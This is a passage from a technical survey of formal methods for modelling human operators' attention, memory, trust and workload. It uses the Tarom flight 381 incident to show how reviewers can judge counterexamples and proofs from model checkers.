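Checking only that the pilot eventually notices a lamp does not help to compare displays, because for any display, however conspicuous, the checker returns a run in which the pilot never looks. The analyst has to limit how long the pilot can overlook the lamp, or assign a probability to noticing it. If the pilot has a 50% chance of noticing at each step, the lamp is still unseen after five steps in about 3% of cases. With a 90% chance, that falls to one in 100,000. Wang and Pinto describe a model called SEEV that could supply such probabilities. It estimates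 how likely an area of the display is to attract attention, based on the area's salience, the effort of looking there, how much information it usually provides and how serious it would be to miss that information.

K also gives the inattentive pilot too much insight. Under K, a pilot who has taken in two dark lamps still considers it possible that a lit one went unseen, whereas people who overlook something often believe it did not happen. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, model this with a well-known experiment in which viewers of a video count the passes between basketball players, and about half fail to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the game.

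Dynamic epistemic logic can model attention. It represents an event, such as a lamp lighting, as a small model that changes the agents' beliefs. For each agent and fact, a variable records whether the agent is paying attention to that fact. An attentive agent learns the fact when an event reveals it. An inattentive agent either keeps their earlier beliefs or adopts a default, such as "nothing has changed". Suppose a pilot is watching only the airspeed when the "locked" lamp lights. Without a default, the pilot remains unsure whether the landing gear is locked. With this default, the pilot comes to believe that the gear is still moving. The logic can also represent a pilot who wrongly believes that they are watching the lamp.

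Under the published definition of these event models, an event that reveals n facts to m agents needs (1 + 2ᵐ)ⁿ cases, so ten lamps need 59,049 cases for one pilot and almost ten million for two. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) presents an exponentially more compact form. It also lets agents attend to any statement, including statements about what others believe or attend to, so an analyst could describe a first officer who tracks what the captain is watching. The paper's example is a researcher who looks for publications in job applications and overlooks contributions to diversity.

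In both logics, the analyst specifies what each agent attends to, so the logics can show the consequences of inattention but not its causes, such as a dim lamp or a busy pilot.

### Forgetting

People remember more than an operator modelled without memory, who forgets a stall warning the moment it stops, and less than one modelled with perfect recall, who remembers every lamp reading since take-off. A nurse may remember a patient's allergy all day but forget after a phone call whether they have changed the delay on a pump. Letting the modelled operator remember a fixed number of recent states does not capture this either, because what the nurse forgets depends on the interruption and the importance of the fact as well as its age.

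A logic of forgetting treats forgetting as an event that can happen at any point. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) describes an approach by Baral and Zhang in which an agent who forgets φ afterwards knows neither φ nor its opposite:

¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ

It also describes an operator by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, [Fg(p)]φ, which means that φ is true after the agent forgets what it knew about p. An analyst could use this to find out what else the nurse loses. The formula

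[Fg(changed)] K (delay = prescribed)

requires that the nurse still know the delay is right after forgetting whether they changed it. Whether it holds depends on what information the nurse has left. If the pump displays the delay, the analyst should keep that reading out of reach of the forgetting operator, since the nurse can simply look again.

*Forgetting complex propositions* (2015) distinguishes forgetting whether something is true from forgetting that it is true. A pilot who forgets whether the landing gear is locked has no view either way, while one who forgets that it is locked no longer knows this but, under the definition, may or may not think it is unlocked.

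Unnoticed forgetting, the most dangerous kind, is still hard to express. Under the standard knowledge operator K, a nurse who does not know whether they changed the delay knows that they do not know, and so has a reason to check. The driver who ran the red light in the cruise-control study had no such doubt. Analysts can represent unnoticed forgetting as a false belief, but they must still decide when it happens. If the operator may forget anything at any time, the checker will find a failure in almost any procedure that relies on memory.

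### Skill and training

The knowledge operator K gives a novice and an expert the same knowledge if they see the same display. In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2024) make knowledge depend on the agent's skills too. For each pair of states, the analyst lists the skills that do not help tell them apart. An agent cannot tell the two states apart if all the agent's skills are on the list.

In the Therac-25 accidents, the console showed "Malfunction 54" when the dose was wrong. Under K, the operator could tell this pause from a harmless one because the codes were different. With Liang and Wáng's method, the analyst can specify that only someone who has learned the codes can tell. The formula

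¬K wrong_dose ∧ (+codes) K wrong_dose

then means that the operator does not know the dose is wrong, but would know after learning the codes.

Liang and Wáng model forgetting as the loss of a skill, which removes everything the agent knew only because of that skill. This fits a pilot whose manual flying skills have faded better than it fits a nurse interrupted by a phone call.

Checking formulas about named skills takes polynomial time, while checking formulas about whether any set of skills would let the agent know something is PSPACE-complete. For a plain fact that is true, the answer to the second question in a finite model is always yes, because the definition requires that for every two different states some skill separates them, even if their displays are identical. The answer therefore doesn't help someone planning a training course to teach operators to recognize such a fact. The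 analyst should instead list the skills that people can actually learn, add all of them to the operator and check again. If the operator still does not know the fact, training in those skills will not help.

### Time to think

K becomes true as soon as the display provides enough evidence. A deadline on K therefore limits how long the machine takes to reveal a fault, not how long the pilot takes to understand it. To include thinking time, the analyst can add a clock and a variable that becomes true when the pilot reaches a conclusion. Suppose a pilot on final approach sees two dark gear lamps and must decide to go around within five seconds:

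AG (both_dark ⇒ AF≤5 decided)

The formula is true if the analyst assumes that the decision takes two to four seconds, but false if it can take six. Tools for timed models can check either version, so the limitation is a lack of data on how long the decision takes.

Psychologists have measured some of these times. Wang and Pinto describe the Hick–Hyman law, which says that people take longer to choose when they have more options. In its usual form, a choice among eight equally likely options adds three times as much delay as a choice between two. They also describe how people respond poorly to a signal that comes shortly after another. An analyst could include both effects, but could not use them to work out how long a crew needs to make sense of three airspeed readings that disagree.

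### Workload

Workload has no generally accepted formal definition. Wang and Pinto report that most researchers treat it as the demand a task makes on several separate mental resources, such as those for seeing, listening and speaking. These demands are hard to combine, so researchers usually have to collect new ratings to find the workload of two tasks done together. A model checker builds large situations out of small steps, so it needs a rule for combining the demands.

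*Using Formal Methods to Reason About Taskload and Resource Conflicts* (Houser, Ma and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by counting tasks. In its model, a person works on a limited number of actions at once, and the rest wait in a queue. The person is overloaded if the queue exceeds its limit. Urgent actions can interrupt less urgent ones, which then go back to waiting.

The team selects a few seconds of a detailed air traffic simulation, and a program turns them into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker then explores other ways those seconds could unfold, and the program converts any counterexample back into a simulation. This lets the team search variations of a scenario that is far too large to check as a whole.

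The method was tested on a simulation of three aircraft approaching Amsterdam with one controller. The simulation lasted 676 seconds and contained 199,204 actions, but only the first five seconds were checked. In that time the controller had six actions to perform and each pilot had one.

| Question | Search depth | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller be overloaded? | 10 steps | Yes | 17 s |
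| Can the controller avoid overload throughout? | 10 steps | No case found | 5 s |
| | 15 steps | No case found | 86 s |
| | 20 steps | Yes | 480 s |
| Can the controller and a pilot work on the same aircraft's route at once? | 10 steps | Yes | 11 s |

When the team ran the 20-step search's schedule in the simulator, the controller was not overloaded. An analyst who had stopped the search at 15 steps might have concluded that overload was unavoidable.

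The overload result depends on the size of the queue. The team let each person work on two actions while three waited, citing the estimate that people can hold seven items in mind, plus or minus two. Their total of five is the lowest value in that range. If all six of the controller's actions fall due together, four have to wait, which is one more than the queue allows. If the total were seven, six actions could not overload the controller. The count also treats a routine clearance and a difficult conflict as equal, so it doesn't measure the mental effort that tasks require.

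### Trust and over-reliance

A pilot who trusts an autopilot more than its record justifies may stop checking it. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced the logic PRTL\* for questions about such trust. They cite a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as a case of over-reliance.

In PRTL\*, each agent has a probability for every state it might be in, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Agents also have goals and intentions. The analyst supplies "preference functions", which represent how likely one agent thinks another is to adopt each goal or intention. The main trust operators are:

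| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CT≥q | A trusts, to degree q or more, that B is able to do the task |
| DT≥q | A trusts, to degree q or more, that B is willing to do it |
| Strong dependence | A trusts B to do the task and does not believe it will happen otherwise |
| Weak dependence | A expects a better result by relying on B than by not relying on B |

The logic evaluates competence using the intention available to B that gives the best chance of success, and willingness using the worst of the intentions B might actually adopt. It then averages over the states A considers possible.

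The difference between trust in competence and trust in "willingness" is useful for describing mode confusion. Suppose a pilot is 80% sure that altitude capture is armed. If it is, the autopilot levels off with probability 0.99, and if not, it keeps climbing. The autopilot could use capture in either case, so the pilot's trust in its competence is 0.99. Trust in its willingness is only 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. A pilot who confuses the two will rely on the autopilot too much.

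Huang and Kwiatkowska define overtrust as trust above a suitable level. If the autopilot's reliability is q according to an independent record, the analyst can check whether DT>q is ever true.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) prove in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* that checking PRTL\* is undecidable, even for formulas about one agent's beliefs. They explain in an extended version that trust depends on the whole history, so the structure to be searched is infinite. In the COGWED example of a machine that may break unseen, if the operator keeps track of time, their degree of belief that the machine is broken would rise from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271 and never return to an earlier value.

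The 2017 paper identifies three restrictions that make checking possible:

| Restriction | Example of a question that remains | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of steps and limited nesting | Could the pilot's trust exceed 0.9 within three steps? | In EXPTIME, and PSPACE-hard |
| One agent's beliefs and trust, with no nesting and none inside a probability operator | Could the pilot's trust ever exceed 0.9? | PSPACE-complete |
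| Only complete belief or trust, about something that stays true once it is true | After a permanent fault, how likely is the pilot to become certain of it? | Polynomial |

The polynomial case is a natural way to test a warning display, but it cannot express overtrust, which usually involves trust of less than 100%. The PSPACE-complete case is the most practical one for overtrust. Huang and Kwiatkowska left building a tool for future work.

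Graded trust logics avoid probabilities. *Quantitative Group Trust* (Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki, 2022) defines the degree of trust as a share of states, much like the degree of belief in the counting version of COGWED. It counts later states in which the truster's recorded opinion of the other agent is the same as now. It leaves out the current state, so an agent can fully trust something that is currently false, whereas a COGWED belief of degree 1 must be currently true. The logic also covers groups and chains, such as a patient who trusts a radiologist on a physician's recommendation. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for models written as programs.

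This is easier to check than full PRTL\*, but like the counting version, it depends on how the analyst divides the states. Bentahar and colleagues also list a rule that needs correcting. It transfers any bound on trust from a statement to its consequences, but only lower bounds transfer. For example, a pilot may have little trust that the autopilot will level off at exactly 5,000 feet but much more trust that it will level off somewhere.

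PRTL\* is the better choice if the analyst has evidence for the preference functions. Wang and Pinto describe experiments in which temporary errors reduced people's trust in automation even though the errors had no lasting effect on the system. A modelled pilot who updates by Bayes' rule might react much less or more than these people did, so the analyst would need to compare the model with measurements of this kind.

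### Vigilance and boredom

Temporal logic can express that a person has been on watch for two hours, but it has no logical operator for being less alert as a result. Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when sonar operators missed weak signals towards the end of their watch. Later studies found that staying alert is hard work, and that people also become bored when they have too little to do.

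An analyst could use a probabilistic model checker and make the chance of noticing an alarm fall with time on watch. This adds a long-running clock to the model, which increases the number of states. The analyst also could not shorten the modelled working day, as Webster and colleagues did for their astronaut, because an operator who tires behaves differently in the last hours than in the first.

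Complacency is harder to model because it depends on how well the automation works. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that people miss more of its failures as it becomes more reliable. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 flights and the crew misses 10% of the failures, so one flight in 10,000 has an unnoticed failure. If the automation became five times as reliable, that rate would fall to one in 50,000 if the crew still missed 10% of failures, but only to one in 12,500 if the crew now missed 40%. A model with a fixed rate of human error would not show this effect.

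Some researchers doubt that such properties are ready for formal models. Dekker and Hollnagel criticised complacency, along with workload, trust and situation awareness, as "folk models" with more common-sense appeal than scientific basis. Parasuraman and colleagues replied that experiments and computational models support the last three. Researchers still have no agreed definition of complacency, so the analyst has to choose one before writing any formula.

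### Belief, time and probability together

A realistic operator model would combine several of these properties. Wang and Pinto's comparison of formal models shows how far the field was from that in 2023. The table has twelve entries, some of which cover several studies:

| Feature | Entries that have it |
|---|---|
| Properties about time | 5 |
| The operator's knowledge or beliefs | 3 |
| Probability | 1 |
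| Knowledge or beliefs together with time or probability | 0 |
| An integrated tool for building and checking models | 0 |

None of the entries focuses on trust, vigilance or boredom. Most of the simulation models in the survey represent time and many represent chance, but none represents what the operator knows or believes.

The table leaves out some relevant work. The Brahms model of Überlingen combined controllers' and pilots' beliefs with activities of varying length, and PRTL\* combines belief with probability, although its published examples concern investors, not operators. Still, the survey is right that such combinations are rare.

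Wang and Pinto suggest several reasons why so few people have applied epistemic logic to operators. Domain experts lack intuitive modelling tools, perhaps because it is unclear what a human operator's "states" should be. Wang and Pinto also mention that suitable checkers are scarce, and that the standard logic assumes perfect reasoning and leaves out ordinary forgetting. A language that combined knowledge, time and probability would make checking intractable, so they call for research on both the language and the algorithms. They add that experts in human factors may need help to build the models or interpret the results.

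Since then, work on attention and skills has extended what an analyst can express but has done less about the other two limits. Liang and Wáng illustrate their logic with an abstract five-state model, and the 2025 attention paper uses job applications, so neither provides measurements of people operating machines.

Askarpour considers the shortage of data a general problem for probabilistic models of people. Data from phones and cameras can show a worker crossing a room, but are too coarse to show them handing a part to a robot. Askarpour suggests that manufacturers, users and researchers pool their activity logs into one dataset for each kind of work, such as industrial assembly. For the models in this section, the logs would also have to record what the operator was looking at and when the operator responded.

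## Deciding how much a result proves

An analysis produces either a counterexample or a proof, and a reviewer needs different evidence to accept each. A counterexample is one sequence of events, so the reviewer only has to establish that it could happen with the real machine and real people. A proof covers every sequence in the model, so the reviewer has to check what the model leaves out, because any missing behaviour might still cause the failure. The checks below apply to both and are easiest to follow on a case where investigators have established what happened.

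### Tarom flight 381

On 24 September 1994 an Airbus A310 with 186 people on board was approaching Paris Orly when it pitched up to 60 degrees, stalled and fell to about 800 feet above the ground before the crew regained control. Nobody was injured. According to BEA's *Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly*, the incident began with the aircraft's speed protection.

In vertical speed mode, the A310 could exceed the speed the crew had selected, but not the limit for its flap setting. At that limit, the automation switched to a mode that flies to the selected altitude. The engines went to idle if that altitude was below the aircraft and to high thrust if it was above.

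The first officer had already selected 4,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. At about 1,700 feet and 195 knots, the captain called for more flap. Moving the flap lever immediately lowered the speed limit from 210 to 195 knots, and the aircraft briefly reached 197. The automation switched to a climb mode without the crew noticing, and the throttles started to advance during the descent.

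### A model without flight equations

Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011) modelled the A320's version of this protection in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*. Differential equations describe how an aircraft moves, and each flap setting has its own equations. A simulator can solve them accurately, but an exhaustive search can handle only a few continuous variables.

Bass and colleagues therefore left the equations out and wrote simple relations between one step and the next, such as

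pitch > 0 ⇒ altitude′ ≥ altitude

where altitude′ is the altitude at the next step. The model permits anything that the relations do not forbid. The checker treats speed and altitude as real numbers and looks for a run of up to 20 steps in which the pilots intend to descend but the aircraft climbs more than 90 feet in one step.

The model checker found a counterexample in a fraction of a second, but its speed jumped from 200 to 401 knots in a single step. The team limited speed changes to 10 knots per step, tied altitude more closely to pitch, and got a better counterexample, in which the target altitude is 3,291 feet.

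| Event | Mode afterwards | Speed (knots) | Speed limit (knots) | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Other | 200 | 400 | 3,000 |
| Pilots select a descent | Fixed angle | 201 | 400 | 2,989 |
| Pilots extend the flaps | Fixed angle | 200 | 180 | 2,988 |
| Speed protection acts | Climb | 201 | 180 | 2,989 |
| Aircraft flies on | Climb | 200 | 180 | 2,990 |
| Aircraft flies on | Climb | 190 | 180 | 3,291 |

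The search also adds to the official account by BEA, which lists the early selection of 4,000 feet as a contributing factor and notes that the published altitude was 2,000 feet. In the counterexample, a target only 300 feet above the aircraft is enough to trigger the climb mode. The real aircraft was at about 1,700 feet, so by the logic BEA describes, selecting 2,000 feet would have triggered it too.

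### Do the model's states match the machine?

In the model, the automation flies the aircraft and makes it climb. On flight 381 the captain had disconnected the autopilots about a minute before the mode changed and held the descent by hand. The aircraft began its steep climb 45 seconds after the change, when the trim had reached its nose-up stop and the thrust had gone to maximum. The BEA thinks the captain moved the trim by mistake, perhaps while reaching for a button that disconnected the autopilot on an older aircraft type.

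The model contains neither the trim nor a pilot flying by hand, but *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions* (Rushby, 2016) presents the incident as confirmation that the modelled scenario is real. The incident supports this claim for the mode change and the rising thrust, but not for the climb. BEA adds that an active autopilot would also have raised the nose and surprised the crew, so the counterexample describes a closely related hazard.

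The last step of the counterexample is also suspicious. The aircraft gains 301 feet with its nose one-fiftieth of a degree up, because the relations set a minimum climb for each pitch angle but no maximum. The mode change in this run is credible despite the unrealistic climb.

The relation between pitch and altitude would be a more serious problem for a proof. The relation holds only if "pitch" means the angle of the flight path. If it means the angle of the nose, the model leaves out real descents, since an airliner on final approach often descends with its nose slightly up, and Air France 447 fell with its nose up. A result of "no surprises" would not cover those descents.

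### Does the local state match what people perceive?

The modelled pilots can see the speed and altitude but not the automation's mode. The real cockpit did display the mode, although the crew apparently were not reading it. An analyst should therefore check the model twice, with and without the mode display in the pilots' local state. The pilots know that the automation is in climb mode only when the display is included. If a requirement passes only with the display, that suggests a problem of attention, and another indicator of the same fact might go unread too. BEA also criticised the label "LVL CHG", for "level change", because it named the process and did not show that speed protection had acted.

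Models can also leave out cues that people get. On the A310, a chime sounds when the speed is 4 knots over the limit. The real crew never heard it for this overspeed, which peaked at 2 knots. In the counterexample the aircraft is 20 knots over, so an A310 crew would have had an audible warning. The analyst should use the checker to find a run in which the overspeed stays below 4 knots, as it did for the real crew.

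People can doubt a system's state even after a clear signal. A distinctive alarm sounded when the captain disconnected the autopilots. Yet after the trim ran to its stop, someone held down the disconnect button for at least 24 seconds, and BEA concluded that the captain doubted whether the autopilot was off.

### Does the property hold only trivially?

Each relation that Bass and colleagues added to their model removed some runs, and two contradictory relations could leave it with no runs at all. The reviewer should ask for evidence that the interesting runs remain, such as one in which the pilots extend the flaps during a descent while satisfying every relation.

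Another useful test is to give the checker properties that should fail. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) found that one wrongly declared variable had made all such properties pass.

An analyst can also weaken an assumption until the proof fails. In *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction* (2014), van Paassen, Bolton and Jiménez modelled the operator of a surveillance drone who has to bring it home before the battery runs out. They proved that the drone always lands in the right place if the operator checks the battery about every 90 seconds. When they lengthened that interval, or the time needed for landing, the checker found a run in which the drone came down elsewhere, so the proof depends on the battery checks.

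A bounded search that finds no violation proves only that none occurs within its step limit. The tool that Bass and colleagues used can remove that limit with k-induction, which proves that no violation occurs in the first k steps and that any k consecutive states without a violation are followed by another state without one.

### Does the result survive a finer division?

The speed-protection model has only two flap positions, retracted and extended, but the real crew moved the flaps from 15 to 20 degrees. At 197 knots the aircraft was within the speed limit for 15 degrees and over the limit for 20, so a model with more flap positions would still produce the surprise. It would also produce it more often, because the surprise could happen whenever the crew select more flap and the limit falls.

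A coarser division of speed could hide it. The analyst might replace the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", and put everything from 190 to 210 knots in "medium". The protection would then never act at these speeds if "medium" counts as within the limit, and always act if it counts as over, so the only safe choice is to allow both outcomes.

A proof that a property always holds in a coarse model carries over to a finer one if the coarse model includes every step the finer one can take, as with Rushby's model of the MD-88. This also applies to requirements about what the operator knows, such as AG (commit ⇒ K (gear = locked)), if states that look alike to the operator also look alike in the coarse model. A finding that the operator lacks knowledge does not carry over, because the state that causes the doubt may exist only in the coarse model. Degrees of belief are even less stable, as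 the Air France 447 analysis showed.

The drone model divides altitude into four values and battery voltage into steps of a tenth of a volt. Five time steps last about 90 seconds, so the model cannot represent anything that happens within a single step of about 18 seconds. A reviewer should ask for a second run with shorter time steps.

### Can anyone reproduce it?

Rushby recommends refining a crude model until its counterexample either disappears or looks realistic, and then reproducing any realistic counterexample in an accurate simulator. Rushby, Gelman and Feigh did this for the speed protection. In 2013 Gelman and colleagues used flight 381 to show why model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), Gelman, Feigh and Rushby report that model checking and simulation both found the surprise,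 and that simulation also found other surprises caused by the same logic.

A model checker finds only the kinds of surprise that the analyst has defined. Bass and colleagues' property covers a strong climb during an intended descent, so the checker would miss an unexpected descent during a climb. Simulation can expose such gaps.

Van Paassen and colleagues automated the comparison. Their program reads the model checker's runs and uses them to operate Paparazzi, an open-source ground station, with a simulated drone. They found good agreement, but had difficulty generating runs varied enough to test the model properly.

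Replaying the checker's runs shows whether the real system can do what the model does, which is the right test for a counterexample. To support a proof, the analyst also needs to record runs of the real system and confirm that the model permits every step. The drone model would fail this second test if an operator went three minutes without checking the battery. To force regular checks, the team made the modelled drone stop until the operator has looked, whereas a real drone keeps flying.

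None of this tests the predictions on people. BEA's investigation used pilots in simulators, but mainly to study how the aircraft handled. The pilots knew about the incident in advance, kept in mind how to cancel the mode change and recognised the trim warning without hesitation. Their performance therefore cannot show whether an unsuspecting crew would be surprised.

Analysts modeled the MD-88 and flight 381 after the surprises had happened, so their results show that the method can recover a known problem. To test its predictions, an analyst would have to list in advance which situations should surprise crews and which should not, then have crews who have not seen the list fly both kinds. In their study of air traffic controllers, Cerone and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing a model with failure patterns from simulator experiments. But they examined which failures were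 possible, not how often people made them.

One surprised crew is enough to confirm a counterexample. Showing that surprises are rare takes many more. If n crews fly a scenario and none is surprised, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For 22 crews, the number in the NASA study behind the MD-88 example, this limit is 13%. Bringing it down to 1% would take about 300 crews.

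Some counterexamples are realistic but unimportant. Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations*, tell analysts to sort them by hand. The reviewer should also see the rejected counterexamples and the reasons for rejecting them. For the life-support system of the Columbus laboratory on the International Space Station, Javaux and colleagues started from a database of operational problems, including failed procedures. Such records provide another test of a model, because one that cannot reproduce the known failures is probably incomplete. The 2014 paper describes work in progress and does not evaluate the method.

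### From a proof to a safety case

A formal result normally forms one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how the parts can fit together. They designed a software co-pilot for air taxis in cities and studied two scenarios:

- Tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable. The co-pilot notices that it disagrees with two other sensors and tells the pilot, who accepts or rejects the diagnosis.
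- The pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing. The co-pilot proposes another site, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

They described the team in AADL, a language for system architecture, and wrote requirements for the pilot and the co-pilot in its extension AGREE. They used AGREE to prove that if both meet their requirements, the team has nine properties. One is that a sensor stays in use if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

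The team wrote the co-pilot as a set of rules in Soar, a system for building agents that reason somewhat like people. A program translated these rules for the model checker nuXmv, and the team ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing. Through formal checking and simulation, they found nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, and one each in the co-pilot's and the pilot's requirements.

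| Claim in the safety case | Evidence | What the reviewer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The team is safe if the pilot and co-pilot meet their requirements | Proof in AGREE | Do the nine properties cover the hazards? |
| The co-pilot meets its requirements | Queries in nuXmv | Do the queries match the requirements? |
| The pilot meets theirs | An assumption | Do real pilots behave this way? |
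| The aircraft and sensors behave as modelled | Data from a flight simulator | Which real behaviours are missing? |

The main assumption is that the pilot answers every warning about a sensor at the next step. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose a requirement on a person. They suggest testing such assumptions in a simulator or building them into the interface, for example by greying out a command when it is not allowed. They leave cases where the pilot answers late or not at all to future work.

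Some of the nine properties add little. One is that the pilot responds to warnings, which restates the assumption. Three others, that no sensor can be the only reliable one, follow from defining a reliable sensor as one that roughly agrees with at least one other. Under this definition, two sensors with the same error would both count as reliable.

The aircraft data also ruled out some counterexamples, including one in which a sensor failed and recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed the fault. A satellite receiver moving between tall buildings could easily fail and recover that quickly, so the reviewer should ask for that counterexample to be restored.

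The weakest link is between the two sets of proofs. The requirement in AGREE is that the co-pilot changes sensor only if the pilot agrees and another reliable sensor is available. The closest formula that the team checked in nuXmv was, in simplified form,

(sensor choice = none) U (pilot agrees ∧ a sensor has failed)

This formula doesn't restrict which sensor the co-pilot chooses afterwards. The co-pilot did fail to check that the new sensor was reliable, which the team discovered by comparing the program with its requirements. The formula also uses "until", which requires the second part to happen eventually, so a proof means that a sensor fails and the pilot agrees in every modelled run. The model therefore cannot include a pilot who always rejects the diagnosis. Adding "or the sensor choice stays at none forever" would allow for that pilot.

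A proof contributes to a numerical safety target only through its assumptions. If the proof is correct, the team can violate a property only when an assumption fails, so

P(violation) ≤ P(pilot does not respond) + P(sensors mislead) + P(model is wrong)

Suppose the pilot misses one warning in 100 and the other two terms add up to one in 100,000. The limit is then just over 1%, and further proofs about the software would hardly lower it. The developer would do better to make the warning harder to miss, or to make the system respond safely when nobody answers it.

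### When the machine contains a learned component

Bhattacharyya and colleagues verified a co-pilot with fixed rules and left learning to future work. A neural network has no such rules to translate and far too many internal states to list. Alves and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty, which is that developers use machine learning mainly where they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic, so they have no complete specification to check the component against. Changes in the outside world can also alter the component's behaviour unpredictably.

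Alves and colleagues note that current aviation practice deals with many hazards by handing control from the automation to the pilot. This requires the pilot to know when the automation has reached its limits:

AG (outside_limits ⇒ K outside_limits)

For a learned component, the analyst may not be able to define "outside_limits" precisely enough to check this.

A designer can model the network as Bass and colleagues modeled the aircraft, leaving out its internal workings and allowing it to produce any output. A safety property that holds in this model will hold however the network behaves, even after retraining. If the property fails, the designer can add a monitor, an ordinary program that blocks outputs outside a stated range, and check the system again. Monitoring is a major part of the approach Alves and colleagues propose. The monitor needs its own reliable source of information, or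 it will accept the same errors as the network.

Under this approach, the operator knows very little. Suppose a camera and a neural network replace the sensor that detects when the landing gear is locked, and the network controls the "locked" lamp. If the model includes the possibility that the network is wrong, the pilot never knows that the gear is locked. The same is true of a lamp that can stick on.

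The analyst then has to use probabilities. Suppose the network is right 99% of the time, whether or not the gear is locked, and the gear fails to lock on one approach in 1,000. If the lamp is lit, the chance that the gear is not locked is about one in 100,000. If the lamp is dark when the gear should be down, the chance of a real failure is only about 9%, so crews may learn to ignore the warning. These figures hold only if the test images resemble what the camera sees in service, including ice, glare and darkness.

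Analysts may also use a language model to draft the formal model or its properties. The model checker will check what the draft states, even if the analyst meant something else. A reviewer can test the draft by adding deliberate faults. In the gear model, for example, the reviewer could make the "locked" lamp light while the gear is in transit, then check the property meant to guarantee that the pilot knows the gear is locked. If that property still passes, the draft does not express the requirement. The reviewer should base the faults on the plain-language requirement, because someone who works from the draft may repeat its misunderstanding.
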